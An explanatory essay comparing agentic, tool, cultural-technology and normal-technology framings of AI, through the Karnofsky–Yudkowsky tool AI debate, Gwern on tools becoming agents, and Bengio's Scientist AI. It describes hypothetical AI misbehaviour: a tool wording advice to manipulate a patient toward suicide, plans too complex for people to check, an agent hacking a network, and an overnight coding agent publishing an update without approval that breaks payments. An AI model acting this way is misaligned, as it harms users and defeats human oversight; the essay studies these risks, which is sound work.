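# AI as a tool, a cultural technology or a normal technology: three alternatives to seeing AI as an agent

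## What are the three framings, and what do they oppose?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds systems for tasks people use their intelligence to do, such as translating a text, recognising a face or writing software. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, much of the public argument about AI has been about what it resembles. Many people compare it to a living being with its own aims, while others compare it to an instrument, a library or electricity. People infer from these comparisons how fast society will change and what governments should do about it.

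### The agentic framing

In the agentic framing, AI is an actor with its own goals, or is about to become one. The historian Yuval Noah Harari said on *The Daily Show*, "AI is not a tool, it is an agent." Margaryan (2025) quotes him in *AI is not an agent* and calls this way of thinking erroneous but increasingly dominant.

The agent framing has a hopeful and a fearful form. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) call the optimists "boomers" and the worried "doomers", and argue that both camps misunderstand AI models in the same way. Optimists expect AI to free people from work and scarcity, while the worried expect it to gain power until people can no longer stop it. Either outcome usually depends on superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Many in both camps expect it to arrive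 through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gives a 60 per cent chance that this process will begin by 2028. The best-known scenario of this kind is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025.

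Two weeks later, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), the essay that gave the opposite view its most popular name. In it, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, complain that utopians and dystopians alike treat AI as "akin to a separate species". Their dispute with the agentic framing is mostly about society.

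### Language models, AI agents and general-purpose technologies

A language model is a statistical model of text. Developers train it on a very large body of human writing, split into words and pieces of words, to estimate how probable any sequence of words is. The probability of a sentence is the probability of its first word, multiplied by that of the second word given the first, then by that of the third given the first two, and so on. To generate text, software picks a next word according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. After "the capital of France is", for example, the model gives "Paris" a high probability and "cheese" a very low one. Developers then adjust the model further. In one common method, as Farrell and colleagues describe, tens of thousands of workers rate the model's answers, and developers use the ratings to make it more likely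 to give the kind of answer that people prefer.

Such a model only produces text. An AI agent is a system, usually a language model with software around it, that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. Engineers call this software a scaffold. Stephan Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, in a May 2026 post on Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, define it as the layer of code, prompts and tooling that lets a model act autonomously by giving it a memory and access to other programs. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the model's text, and the model uses that result to write the next command. This loop continues until the task is finished or something stops it. Claude Code, which lets Anthropic's Claude models work as programmers, is one such scaffold.

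What counts as "little" direction varies a good deal. In May 2026 Google announced that a few dozen agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, for $916.92 in computing fees. Rabanser and colleagues pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long, and that Google had not defined what counted as human intervention. They still took the run as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods on some tasks without getting stuck.

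The word "agent" has a stricter meaning in philosophy and psychology than in engineering. Margaryan holds that an agent acts with forethought and intention, and regulates and reflects on its own conduct. She thinks present machines can do none of these things. A programmer can use AI agents every day and still reject the framing of AI as an agent. What these products do when nobody is directing them is better evidence of whether they are agents than their name is.

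A general-purpose technology is used across most of the economy, and its benefits depend on many later applications. Electricity is the standard example. Factories gained little from power stations until owners rebuilt the factories around electric power. Thompson adds the car and the internet. The term describes economic reach, not whether a machine has goals. Someone who expects superintelligence can consistently call AI a general-purpose technology, so the label alone is not enough to choose between the framings.

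### The three alternatives

In the tool framing, AI is, or should be built as, an instrument that produces results for people to use as they decide. The framing has no single founding text. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in 2012 that developers build tools rather than agents. More recently, the philosophers Josiah Ober and John Tasioulas have argued for "intelligent tools" that help people to flourish and do not act as their proxies. Margaryan, who cites them, contrasts the tool framing with two rivals. The first is AI as a competitor that will displace people, a view she attributes to Harari. The second is AI as a collaborator, which much business writing presents as a friendly partner. She rejects the second as firmly as the first, arguing that collaboration requires parties of similar standing who can intend things and bear responsibility for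 them. A tool can do neither, so in her account the person stays "at the helm".

Farrell, Gopnik and their co-authors Cosma Shalizi and James Evans set out the cultural technology framing in *Science* in March 2025, though Gopnik, a developmental psychologist, had argued for it earlier. A cultural technology changes how people pass on and gain access to what others know, as writing, print and libraries did. They also compare large models with social technologies, such as markets and bureaucracies, which systematically organise relations among people. They argue that a large model lets its users draw on information that other people have accumulated, and reorganises that information in the process. They accept that a machine might one day be an agent that perceives the world, revises its beliefs and sets itself new goals, since human brains do so, but they hold that language models are not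 agents of this kind and that making them larger will not change that.

Narayanan and Kapoor's normal technology framing is the broadest in scope. It covers everything called AI, including systems without a language model, which is why they write "AI as normal technology" rather than "a normal technology". "Normal" means that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, in spreading gradually and staying under human control. The word does not imply that AI's effects will be minor. In a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk for the magazine Persuasion, Narayanan compared the likely scale of the change to that of the industrial revolutions and expected it to take decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say the core of the thesis is that a long chain of causes lies between a more capable model and an effect on society.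 Benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, and people and institutions can influence what happens at each link of the chain.

The three framings are easy to confuse because their vocabularies overlap. Narayanan and Kapoor also call AI a tool, and Farrell and colleagues borrow the phrase "general purpose technologies". But Farrell and colleagues separate cultural technologies from steam and electricity, whose effects on culture they regard as indirect. Their comparison of AI to markets also doesn't imply that people control it, since nobody steers a market the way a carpenter steers a saw. They recall how central banks reduced the economy to a few key variables, paid little attention to housing and so helped to bring on the 2008 financial crisis. The tool framing doesn't imply any particular pace of change, since an instrument that people firmly control could still spread through the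 economy in two years.

| Framing | Agency | Speed of change | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | AI has, or will have, its own goals | Sudden, within years | Align superintelligence and limit access to it |
| Tool | Rests with the user | No set timetable | Design for human control |
| Cultural technology | Rests with people, whose knowledge models reorganise | No set timetable; possibly profound effects | Build new institutions, as with print |
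| Normal technology | Rests with people and organisations | Gradual, over decades | Resilience and ordinary regulation |

The governance entry for the agentic framing best fits people who fear superintelligence, since optimists may want it sooner. "Align" there means to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Resilience is a policy of helping society withstand and recover from harm, rather than keeping a technology from spreading.

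### Four kinds of claim

A sentence such as "AI is a tool" can be a description, a prediction, a prescription or a figure of speech. As a description, it is about current systems, and a critic can test it by examining them. As a prediction, it is about later systems or their effects, and only events can confirm it. As a prescription, it is about how people should build or treat AI, and its merit depends on the values behind it and on whether anyone can carry it out. As a figure of speech, it is neither true nor false, and it is worth keeping if it leads people to sensible expectations.

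Narayanan and Kapoor openly present "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription. They deny that humanlike intelligence is an accurate picture of present systems, expect change to take decades, and want people to keep control. In the guide, they explain that the prediction and the prescription are hard to separate because human choices could still bring about very different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*, so the thesis is ["as much a prescription as a prediction"](S3).

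Readers have taken the phrase as a figure of speech, though the authors did not offer it as one. A reviewer in the online law journal Jotwell expects it to produce "constructive misinterpretation", because "normal" makes sense only in contrast to the extraordinary claims of those who believe most strongly in humanlike AI. Mounk told Narayanan that anything on the scale of electricity still seemed rather abnormal to him. The authors concede that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but say they kept "normal" to distance themselves from the superintelligence view.

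The parts depend on different evidence, so one can be wrong while another is right. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a company's network without permission. This is evidence against describing present AI as safely under control. It has little bearing on predictions about how fast hospitals or law firms will adopt AI, and it may strengthen the case for the prescription that people should control such systems more tightly.

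Some critics accept one part of the thesis and reject another. Thompson accepts that effects on jobs have been slow but rejects the reassurance about risk. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 that they had always made two arguments. Their argument about jobs depends on the time firms need to build products and reorganise work. Their argument about misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and an attacker need not wait for any organisation to adopt anything. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the Substack writer oliviahelens calls the picture of AI as merely a new tool "deeply wrong", but says the policy conclusions may be correct because an abnormal technology makes it even more important not to slow down the defenders.

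The independence has limits, though. Narayanan told Mounk that if the transformation came within a year or two, ordinary remedies such as retraining workers would be useless, because nothing could happen fast enough. His advice to rely on normal policy therefore depends on his forecast of slow change, and strong evidence against the forecast would also weaken the advice. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* similarly concedes that if the thesis is wrong, it is more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong, and even more so if recursive self-improvement is achieved. It also maintains that a breakthrough in capability should not by itself cast doubt on the thesis, which predicts slow impact. That is consistent, but it rules out the kind of evidence that arrives soonest, so the forecast has to be judged on adoption, employment and harm.

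### One user's system and society's technology

People also confuse the question of how a user should think of one system with the question of how a legislature should think of AI as a whole. A user may get better work out of a coding agent by briefing it like an intern, while a legislature has to decide who answers for the damage AI does. Narayanan and Kapoor address only the second question. In a note to the essay, they set aside whether an individual user does well to picture a particular system as a tool or as something humanlike, such as a co-worker or a tutor.

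How someone treats a chatbot need not match how they think about AI in general. A user who treats a chatbot as a tutor may still want ordinary product law to apply to the company that sells it, and a user who treats it as a glorified search engine may fear what its successors will do. If an experiment found that people worked better with a chatbot they regarded as a colleague, that would not count against the normal technology framing. It would be more of a problem for Margaryan's tool framing, because she wants individuals to stay in control of each system they use and wants designers, teachers and lawmakers to start from the same idea.

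## What does it mean to say that an AI system is a tool?

People who call an AI system a tool may mean that it only gives advice, that somebody owns it and is responsible for what it does, or that its user treats it as an aid to their own decisions. A pocket calculator is a tool in all three senses, but an AI agent can be a tool in one sense and not another, so people who call it a tool need to say which sense they mean. The most exact account of a tool as something that only advises came from Karnofsky's dispute with the Singularity Institute, a research organisation that expected superhuman AI and studied how to make it safe.

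### A program that advises

Karnofsky published a long critique of the Singularity Institute in May 2012, and a reader reposted one part of it as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. In that part, he objects that the institute assumed any advanced AI would be an agent, and so overlooked a safer kind, the tool. As he defines them, both first calculate which action would do most to raise some quantity P, using a fixed body of data D. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, giving the best action, its likely consequences and other actions that score well, whereas an agent carries out the best action.

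Let f(a, D) be the program's prediction, from data D, of what would happen if someone took action a. Both programs look for the action a* that maximizes P(f(a, D)). The tool prints a*, while the agent executes it. Karnofsky thought it was a category error to describe the tool as "wanting" P, because neither of its steps is an instruction to increase P in the world.

Karnofsky's example is Google Maps. Suppose a driver asks for the quickest way to the airport. The software scores several routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one, say 40 minutes by motorway. If she dislikes motorways, she can change a setting and get a 50-minute route through the suburbs. She can print the route, email it or ignore it. The program doesn't count her acceptance of the route as a success, so he saw no reason to expect it to trick her. A self-driving car that made the same calculation and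 then drove the route would be an agent.

Karnofsky thought that people could run almost any existing software in a "tool mode". Watson, the IBM computer that competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, spoke its answers aloud, but it could instead display its top candidates with a score beside each. He expected advanced AI to work like this by default. People could then examine a plan before anyone acted on it, and could use the tool to work out how to build a safe agent.

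Karnofsky insisted that his tool was different from "Oracle AI", a system that only answers questions, which the institute's researchers had already discussed. He had come across two versions of the oracle. One has goals hostile to people, who keep it shut off from the world and try to extract answers from it. The other has a carefully designed utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome, that leaves it "wishing" to answer helpfully. Either way, the oracle has a goal of its own, which could give it a motive to do things besides answering. The programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn worried, for example, that an oracle might turn the whole planet into computing hardware to settle a hard question. Karnofsky's tool has no such goal. It scores the options for one query, displays them and stops. He seems to have arrived at this distinction late, since in his exchange with Tallinn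 a year earlier, published as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), he still called his imagined all-purpose Google Maps "a form of Oracle".

Karnofsky agreed with Tallinn that such a tool would be enormously dangerous, because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. He also drew the line between tool and agent less sharply than his definitions suggest. Some critics objected that a program needs to collect data before it can score anything, and that collecting data is itself an action. He replied that the tool could treat its data as fixed and recommend collecting more. Programmers could also let it take a few safe actions, such as querying a database, and drop human review of other steps once experience had shown that they worked. A program that gains permissions in this way gradually becomes an agent.

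### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He argued that such a tool is easy to describe in English but hard to build. Karnofsky had sketched it for Tallinn as a few lines of code that would go through all possible actions, predict the outcome of each, score it and report the best. Yudkowsky listed four parts that nobody knew how to build: one to work out what the user wants, one to predict consequences, one to find good plans without trying every plan, and one to explain the result. Even a route planner doesn't check every route, and some of the faster search methods guarantee only that the answer is within a known margin of the best. On an open-ended problem, such as curing a disease, the top-ranked plan would depend on which plans the search finds easily as well as on how plans are scored.

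Yudkowsky was right about the difficulty, but an agent needs most of the same parts. He said himself that the two programs would be more alike inside than outside. He argued that leaving out the last step, executing the plan, does not make the other steps safe or easy, and that the institute's expertise would still be necessary. That is a good answer to Karnofsky's criticism of the institute, but it does not remove the difference between displaying a plan and executing it.

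Developers have since obtained rough versions of all four parts by training language models. A chatbot can take a vague request in English, suggest a plan and explain it. Like Google Maps, it only displays its output, but it lacks the structure that made Karnofsky trust the display. A language model contains no list of actions ranked by a quantity its programmers chose. When a user asks for its reasons, the model only generates more text, which may not match the calculation that produced the answer.

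A program that only displays text also affects the people who read it, and it can choose the text for that effect. Yudkowsky took an example from a reader's comment, in which a patient asks how to get rid of a disease as cheaply as possible. The program answers that he will certainly die of it soon, and he despairs and kills himself. This gets rid of the disease at no cost, and the prediction of an early death comes true.

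Karnofsky replied in the comments that a fixed routine could handle the display without scoring how the reader reacts. Yudkowsky doubted that any fixed routine could explain a complicated plan. If there are two ways to get someone's grandmother out of a burning house, and one destroys her music collection, a useful explanation has to mention the music. The program can pick that out from thousands of other effects only if it has some grasp of what people value.

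Yudkowsky has the stronger argument in the case of language models. Developers adjust chatbots using people's ratings, so human reactions influence how a chatbot words every explanation. This doesn't show that any chatbot is trying to manipulate its users, but the usual way of making chatbots helpful does introduce the influence that Karnofsky wanted to keep out of the reporting step.

### Plans that people cannot check

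Yudkowsky's next objection was that people may be unable to judge what the tool shows them. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but the reason for the move was a tree of billions of possible continuations. A more advanced program might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could tell by reading the sequence whether the protein would fold as predicted. If the programmers require plans to be understandable, the program may select plans that only seem understandable.

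The researcher Stuart Armstrong took this further in *Tools versus agents*. A superintelligent program's best plan would probably be a list of steps, such as running an algorithm, funding a laboratory and emailing a politician, rather than a plain description such as "cure all diseases". People would have to rely on the program's summary of where the steps lead, and Armstrong concluded that writing good summaries is nearly the whole problem. People could not pick the best summary by comparing several, because they would not know what plan each one described.

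This does less damage when people can check a result without following the reasoning behind it, as they often can. A chess player can try the move in practice games, a laboratory can make the protein and test it on cells, and the driver will notice whether she has reached the airport. Checks like these work when the result comes quickly and a failure does little harm, so they can't be used to test a plan to reorganise a country's banks.

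Despite his criticism, Armstrong granted that a tool would be safer than an agent in some cases. If a plan consisted of killing people one after another, an agent could complete it, while people following a tool's instructions would grow suspicious after the first or second death and stop. He still thought the tool was only slightly safer, because a program searching for plans that succeed would tend to find plans that people do not want to stop until it is too late. His argument assumes a superintelligence, and one reader objected that Karnofsky had probably imagined something less powerful and easier to inspect.

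With present systems, this protection depends on whether the person can review what the system proposes. An engineer who reads a ten-line change to a program before accepting it is making the decision. If she accepts ten thousand lines in a morning, more than she can read, her approval protects nobody, even though the system has advised and she has approved, as Karnofsky's definition requires.

### Was the tool the obvious design?

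Karnofsky complained that he could find almost no public argument for why advanced AI had to be an agent. Some authors built the assumption into their definition of AI. Years later, K. Eric Drexler made a related complaint in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He observed that studies of superintelligence usually treat AI as a mind inside a rational agent, and so borrow an abstraction that began as an idealised model of human decision makers.

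Yudkowsky replied that building a tool had not been the obvious solution to anyone else either. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of the field, had not proposed it, and neither had the leading textbook. This defends the institute against the charge of negligence, but it doesn't show that the idea was bad.

Yudkowsky's evidence from ordinary software is stronger. Karnofsky had told Tallinn that almost all software to date makes predictions and suggestions for a human partner. Yudkowsky pointed out that computers reallocate memory, car electronics adjust the fuel mixture, factory robots move and trading programs buy shares within microseconds, all without human approval. People notice the software that waits for their approval and forget the rest. In most cases, he argued, getting human advice takes too much time or effort, or adds too little, to be worthwhile. These examples refute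 the claim that software usually advises, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that it could. Every program on the list also has a narrow range of actions that its engineers worked out beforehand.

In 2011 Tallinn had already told Karnofsky that someone could turn the predictor into an agent by writing a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries it for the best next action and carries that action out. Karnofsky thought this was probably right, but added that Google Maps doesn't drive a car unless the car's owner connects the two, which he called "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

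The scaffold that turns a language model into an agent is very close to Tallinn's master program. Chatbots that only displayed text reached the public first, much as Karnofsky would have expected, but developers found it fairly easy and extremely tempting to connect them to programs that act on their output. The writer Gwern Branwen has argued that competition will keep pushing developers to build agents. Karnofsky's definition still describes a real difference between tools and agents, but a tool may not remain one, since turning it into an agent may take only a short program and no new model.

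### Ownership and responsibility

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who has worked on humanoid robots, uses the word "tool" for something that Karnofsky would call an agent. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (Bryson, 2010), she defines a robot as any artificial entity in the real world that turns perception into action. A digital assistant that listens and talks is a robot by this definition, and she calls it "an agent, an actor". But she holds that legal and moral responsibility for a robot's actions should be the same as for any other tool. The operator is normally at fault for any damage it does, though the company that built it may be at fault if it malfunctions because of poor manufacture.

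She argues that people should not be able to shift the blame to robots, because people design, build, own and run them, and determine their goals, either directly or by deciding how the machines will learn. She compares blaming a robot to blaming the privates at Abu Ghraib, the American military prison in Iraq where guards abused detainees, while excusing the chain of command that put them there. She also describes an unstaffed railway station early on a Sunday. When the train fails to stop, nobody is there to apologise or to order a taxi to the airport. The railway has saved on wages and has also lowered the standard of service it is accountable for. On the radio programme behind Philosophy Talk's *Could Robots Be Persons?*, she opposed legal personhood for machines for the same reason, saying it would let designers escape liability for what their products do.

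The title caused trouble. By "slaves" Bryson meant servants that people own, and she says in the chapter that she does not mean owned people. In *clones should not be slaves* (Bryson, 2015), she explains that she had assumed no human being may be a slave, and had expected readers to understand that she was saying robots are not human. She adds that owning a modified human clone would be unethical. Her position is therefore partly a rule for designers. She writes in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* that people are "obliged not to build AI we are obliged to".

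The weak point in Bryson's argument is the word "determine". A company that trains a language model decides how the model will learn. That is a good reason to hold the company responsible, but a much weaker reason to expect that it can predict or control everything the model does. Similarly, dog owners are responsible for a bite even though the dog has aims of its own, and paying for the damage does not make the dog more obedient. Bryson's argument supports holding owners to account after an accident, which gives them a motive to prevent the next one, but ownership is not evidence that they are able to prevent it.

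Jaron Lanier, also a computer scientist, takes a similar position in *There Is No A.I.*, a 2023 essay in The New Yorker. He recommends regarding AI as a tool, not as a creature, because he thinks this is the most pragmatic course. He writes that nobody can be sure whether machines have minds, so people remain free to choose how they classify the software, and they will manage it better if they don't treat it as a mystery. He also admits that badly designed technology could lead to human extinction.

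For Lanier, the people behind the machine include those who wrote the texts and made the pictures it was trained on. He describes a large model as a form of social collaboration, something like a Wikipedia with far more data, blended statistically. This idea is close to the cultural technology framing. He therefore proposes "data dignity", which would mean tracing the people whose work most influenced a particular result, and perhaps paying them. If a parent asked for an animated film of their children in a world of talking cats painted in oils, the system would identify certain painters, cat portraitists and voice actors as essential to the result. Lanier thinks tracing would also make models easier to control. Someone who wanted to know why a chatbot was giving nasty replies might learn that it was drawing on a soap opera, and could adjust the inputs.

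Tracing seems less helpful for a system that acts. If an agent deletes a company's records, the texts it learned to write commands from may explain part of what happened, but investigators will also want to know who gave it permission to delete anything. Lanier's own example of an accident is more relevant here than his remedy. Boeing's 737 MAX had a feature that corrected the flight path and sometimes counteracted the pilots, and two of the aircraft crashed with heavy loss of life. Lanier blames the way Boeing integrated the feature into its sales, training, cockpit interface and manuals, which left pilots not knowing how to respond. The feature was a tool in Lanier's sense, since people had made it and failed to explain it, but clearly not in Karnofsky's, since it moved the aircraft without the pilots' approval.

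### A way of using a system

Karnofsky's remark about Watson contains another sense of "tool". A system that can act may still serve as a tool when its user only wants suggestions. In this sense, whether a system is a tool depends on how it is used on a given occasion, and can change while its design stays the same. LessWrong, the forum where Karnofsky and Yudkowsky argued, conflates the senses in its short definition of tool AI as a type of AI that is ["built to be used as a tool"](S18) by its creators, without action and goal-seeking of its own.

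The definition on LessWrong doesn't make clear what to call a system built to act that someone uses only for advice.

An AI system can be a tool in one sense but not in another, as a coding agent at a payments company shows. In the morning an engineer asks it why a test is failing. It lists three possible repairs, and she picks one and types it in herself. In the evening she tells it to fix whatever else is broken and goes home. Overnight it edits the code, runs the tests and publishes an update, after which customers can't pay.

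The system was designed to be able to act, so it was never a tool in Karnofsky's sense. The engineer used it as a tool in the morning and as an agent at night. For Bryson, it was a tool throughout, and the customers should complain to the company. The company may in turn have a complaint against the developer that rents it the model, if the developer was at fault.

Conversely, a system can be a tool in what it does and how people use it, but not in the sense that someone is responsible for it. Suppose an unknown person downloads a free language model and offers it to the public as a medical adviser. The model only displays text, and patients use it only for advice, but if the advice is wrong, they may find nobody who answers for it.

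| Case | Built without the means to act | Someone identifiable answers for it | Used only for advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner on a phone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coding agent in the morning | No | Yes | Yes |
| Coding agent overnight | No | Yes | No |
| Anonymous medical chatbot | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |

The company's managers might tell reporters the next day that the agent is only a tool. They would be right if they meant that the company is responsible, but wrong if they meant that the system could not have done anything without a person's approval, because it published the update at night without that approval.

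## Do tools get turned into agents?

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by Gwern Branwen, argues that most users will end up letting their AI systems act without approving each step, as the engineer at the payments company did when she went home and left her coding agent working. Gwern uses "tool AI" roughly as Karnofsky did, for a system that answers questions while people decide and act. For example, a drug company might train a model to predict which chemicals will work as medicines and leave the trials to doctors. Gwern thinks this arrangement is unstable because systems that act are worth more to their users, and because choosing actions also makes a system better at answering questions. The "want" in his title is a figure of speech for these pressures.

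### People as the slowest step

The economic half of the argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule in computer engineering about the gain from speeding up one part of a process. If a job needs both human and machine time, even an infinitely fast machine can't eliminate the human time. In Gwern's example of high-frequency trading, if a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in each decision, no improvement in the algorithm can make the firm more than twice as fast, and a rival without a supervisor doesn't have that limit. The human share of the total time also grows as the machine improves, so every better model makit more profitable to remove the person. Gwern adds that a firm may even replace its reviewers with an AI that is worse in most respects, if it is much faster or cheaper.

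Suppose, for example, that an agent has a task of 200 steps and needs 30 seconds for each. If a person takes five minutes to approve every step, the approvals take 1,000 minutes and the agent's own work takes 100. Even a model that worked instantly would shorten the job by only 9 per cent. If the person approves once every 20 steps, the ten approvals take 50 minutes, and the whole job takes two and a half hours instead of more than 18.

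But the person can no longer stop a mistake before the agent builds on it. If step 3 is wrong, the agent takes 17 more steps before anyone looks, and if one of those deletes a backup or emails customers, the review comes too late. She also has only 15 seconds to review each step. If she gave every step the original five minutes, the ten reviews would take 16.7 hours again, so most of the time saved comes from looking less closely. A firm could instead require approval only before irreversible steps, but someone would have to know in advance which steps those are.

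Approving every step doesn't guarantee careful review either. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that having an overseer does not ensure reliable oversight, and that long use of automated systems weakens the skills an overseer needs. Gwern found a similar decline in "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of a program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the program did most of the playing and the person picked among its suggestions. From about 2007, players increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

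Mitchell and colleagues want developers to design agents around the needs of the people who supervise them, while Gwern concludes that at some point there is little reason to keep the supervisor. Chess is an unusually favorable example for his conclusion because the result is clear and a lost game hurts nobody. But a hospital may want a doctor who can refuse a treatment, even if she slows the system down and is sometimes wrong. Gwern predicts constant pressure to adopt agents but gives no date, and he concedes that regulation, or fear of a rare disaster such as someone hacking a fleet of drones, could slow or stop their adoption.

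### Does choosing make a system more capable?

Gwern begins his technical argument with a short proof that the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always decline to act and simply answer, so it can do whatever a tool can do. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

A program can often learn from far less data if it chooses the data itself. Suppose a chemical is harmless below some dose between 0 and 1 and harmful above it, and a program has to locate the threshold to within ε. If it is given test results for random doses, it needs on the order of 1/ε of them, because few will fall near the threshold. If the program picks the doses, it can test 0.5 first, then the middle of whichever half contains the threshold, and so on. Each test halves the interval, so it needs about log₂(1/ε) tests. Finding the threshold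 to within a thousandth therefore takes about ten chosen tests, compared with roughly a thousand random ones. Gwern cites a general result of this form from research on active learning, in which a program requests the most informative data.

He also points to AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. It first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became better than any human only by playing against itself and trying positions that weren't in the records. Learning only from records would be even harder for a program that controls a robot arm, because a long list of random arm movements would probably include no successful grip to learn from.

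Gwern also counts many other things as actions, including how a neural network weighs the parts of its input. This stretches the word, because language models do this weighting, known as attention, for every word they produce, even in a chatbot that only displays text. AlphaGo's self-play is better evidence, but it took place during training, and its owners could have used the finished program only to recommend moves. The technical argument is therefore a good reason for developers to let models act during training, but a weaker reason to let the finished product act without supervision. It is strongest when the useful information lies outside the model. A coding agent that runs its own program gets the error message and tries again, while a model that can only suggest code doesn't get the error message until someone reports it.

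### What happened after 2012

In the 2023 LessWrong discussion *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, readers compared Karnofsky's forecast that advanced AI would be a tool by default with Gwern's forecast. One reader credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but thought Gwern was winning because people were turning these systems into agents as fast as they could. Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, describes a later change in One Useful Thing's *Agency and Agents*. For much of the last few years, he writes, AI did nothing until someone asked it for something in a chat window. Even when it could do hours of work, a person generally had to decide what the work was, but by August 2026 this was no longer always true.

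The best-known measurements of this change come from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. METR finds out how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, then estimates a model's "50 per cent time horizon", the length of task at which the model succeeds on half of its attempts. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019.

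These figures are approximate. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The UK AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer than that.

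A time horizon refers to how long people need for a task, and the agent may take much more or less time. It is also a poor guide to when people can stop checking, since a model with a 16-hour horizon fails at half the tasks of that length. But the figures do show that a user who approves every step now holds back far more work than a user of GPT-4 did, and Gwern expected people to give up approving in that situation. Karnofsky's forecast fitted the first chatbots, but Gwern's better describes 2025 and 2026.

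### Drexler's services

Developers took this direction, but that doesn't prove they had to. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler describes an alternative called Comprehensive AI Services, a growing collection of systems that each do a bounded task. For example, a translation service translates a document and stops. Some of the services develop new services, so the collection could come to cover nearly every task, and speed up AI research, without containing any system that pursues long-term goals of its own.

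According to Gwern's summary, Drexler expects narrow tools to win economically despite the benefits of agency. This view has some merit, because a customer who wants a contract translated gains nothing if the translation system also pursues long-term goals. But the market has so far favoured general models over a separate system for each trade, with the same company selling its model to programmers, lawyers and students.

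A bounded service can also act without anyone's approval, as the payments company's agent did on its one overnight job. Drexler has a reasonable answer to the fear that competition will produce agents with broad and lasting aims. He has a much weaker answer to the pressure to remove human approval, since a service that works overnight is worth more than one that waits for approval.

### Scientist AI

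Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, wants to build capable AI that isn't an agent. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call it Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would produce theories that explain its data and use them to estimate how probable an answer or event is. They suggest using it to help human scientists, check the actions that AI agents propose, and help researchers build more capable AI safely.

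*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to train the central part, the predictor. Developers would first convert ordinary text into records of who claimed what. "The drug works" becomes "this author wrote that the drug works", and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. This is meant to let it explain what people write, including their lies and ambitions, without learning to imitate them. Training would also never reward the predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers, so readers' reactions would not shape how it words them. Yudkowsky's objection to Karnofsky relied on readers' reactions having that influence.

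Separate code, which people can inspect, would then determine what to do with a prediction. The code obtains two probabilities from the predictor: that of a harmful event the designers want to avoid if the system releases an answer, and that of the same event if it withholds the answer. It converts each probability p into log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if the first figure exceeds the second by at least a set threshold. For example, if releasing an answer raised the risk from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, the log-odds would rise by about 0.69, and a system with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the answer. The same test can block an action that an agent proposes.

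The predictor might be dangerous, for instance by repeatedly underestimating a harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, where possible predictors are grouped by the size of their training error. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the risk would be at most one in a million. They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many mistakes in the same direction. In their example, a predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and to harm 100 users it has to misjudge 100 critical replies to each. If one predictor in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

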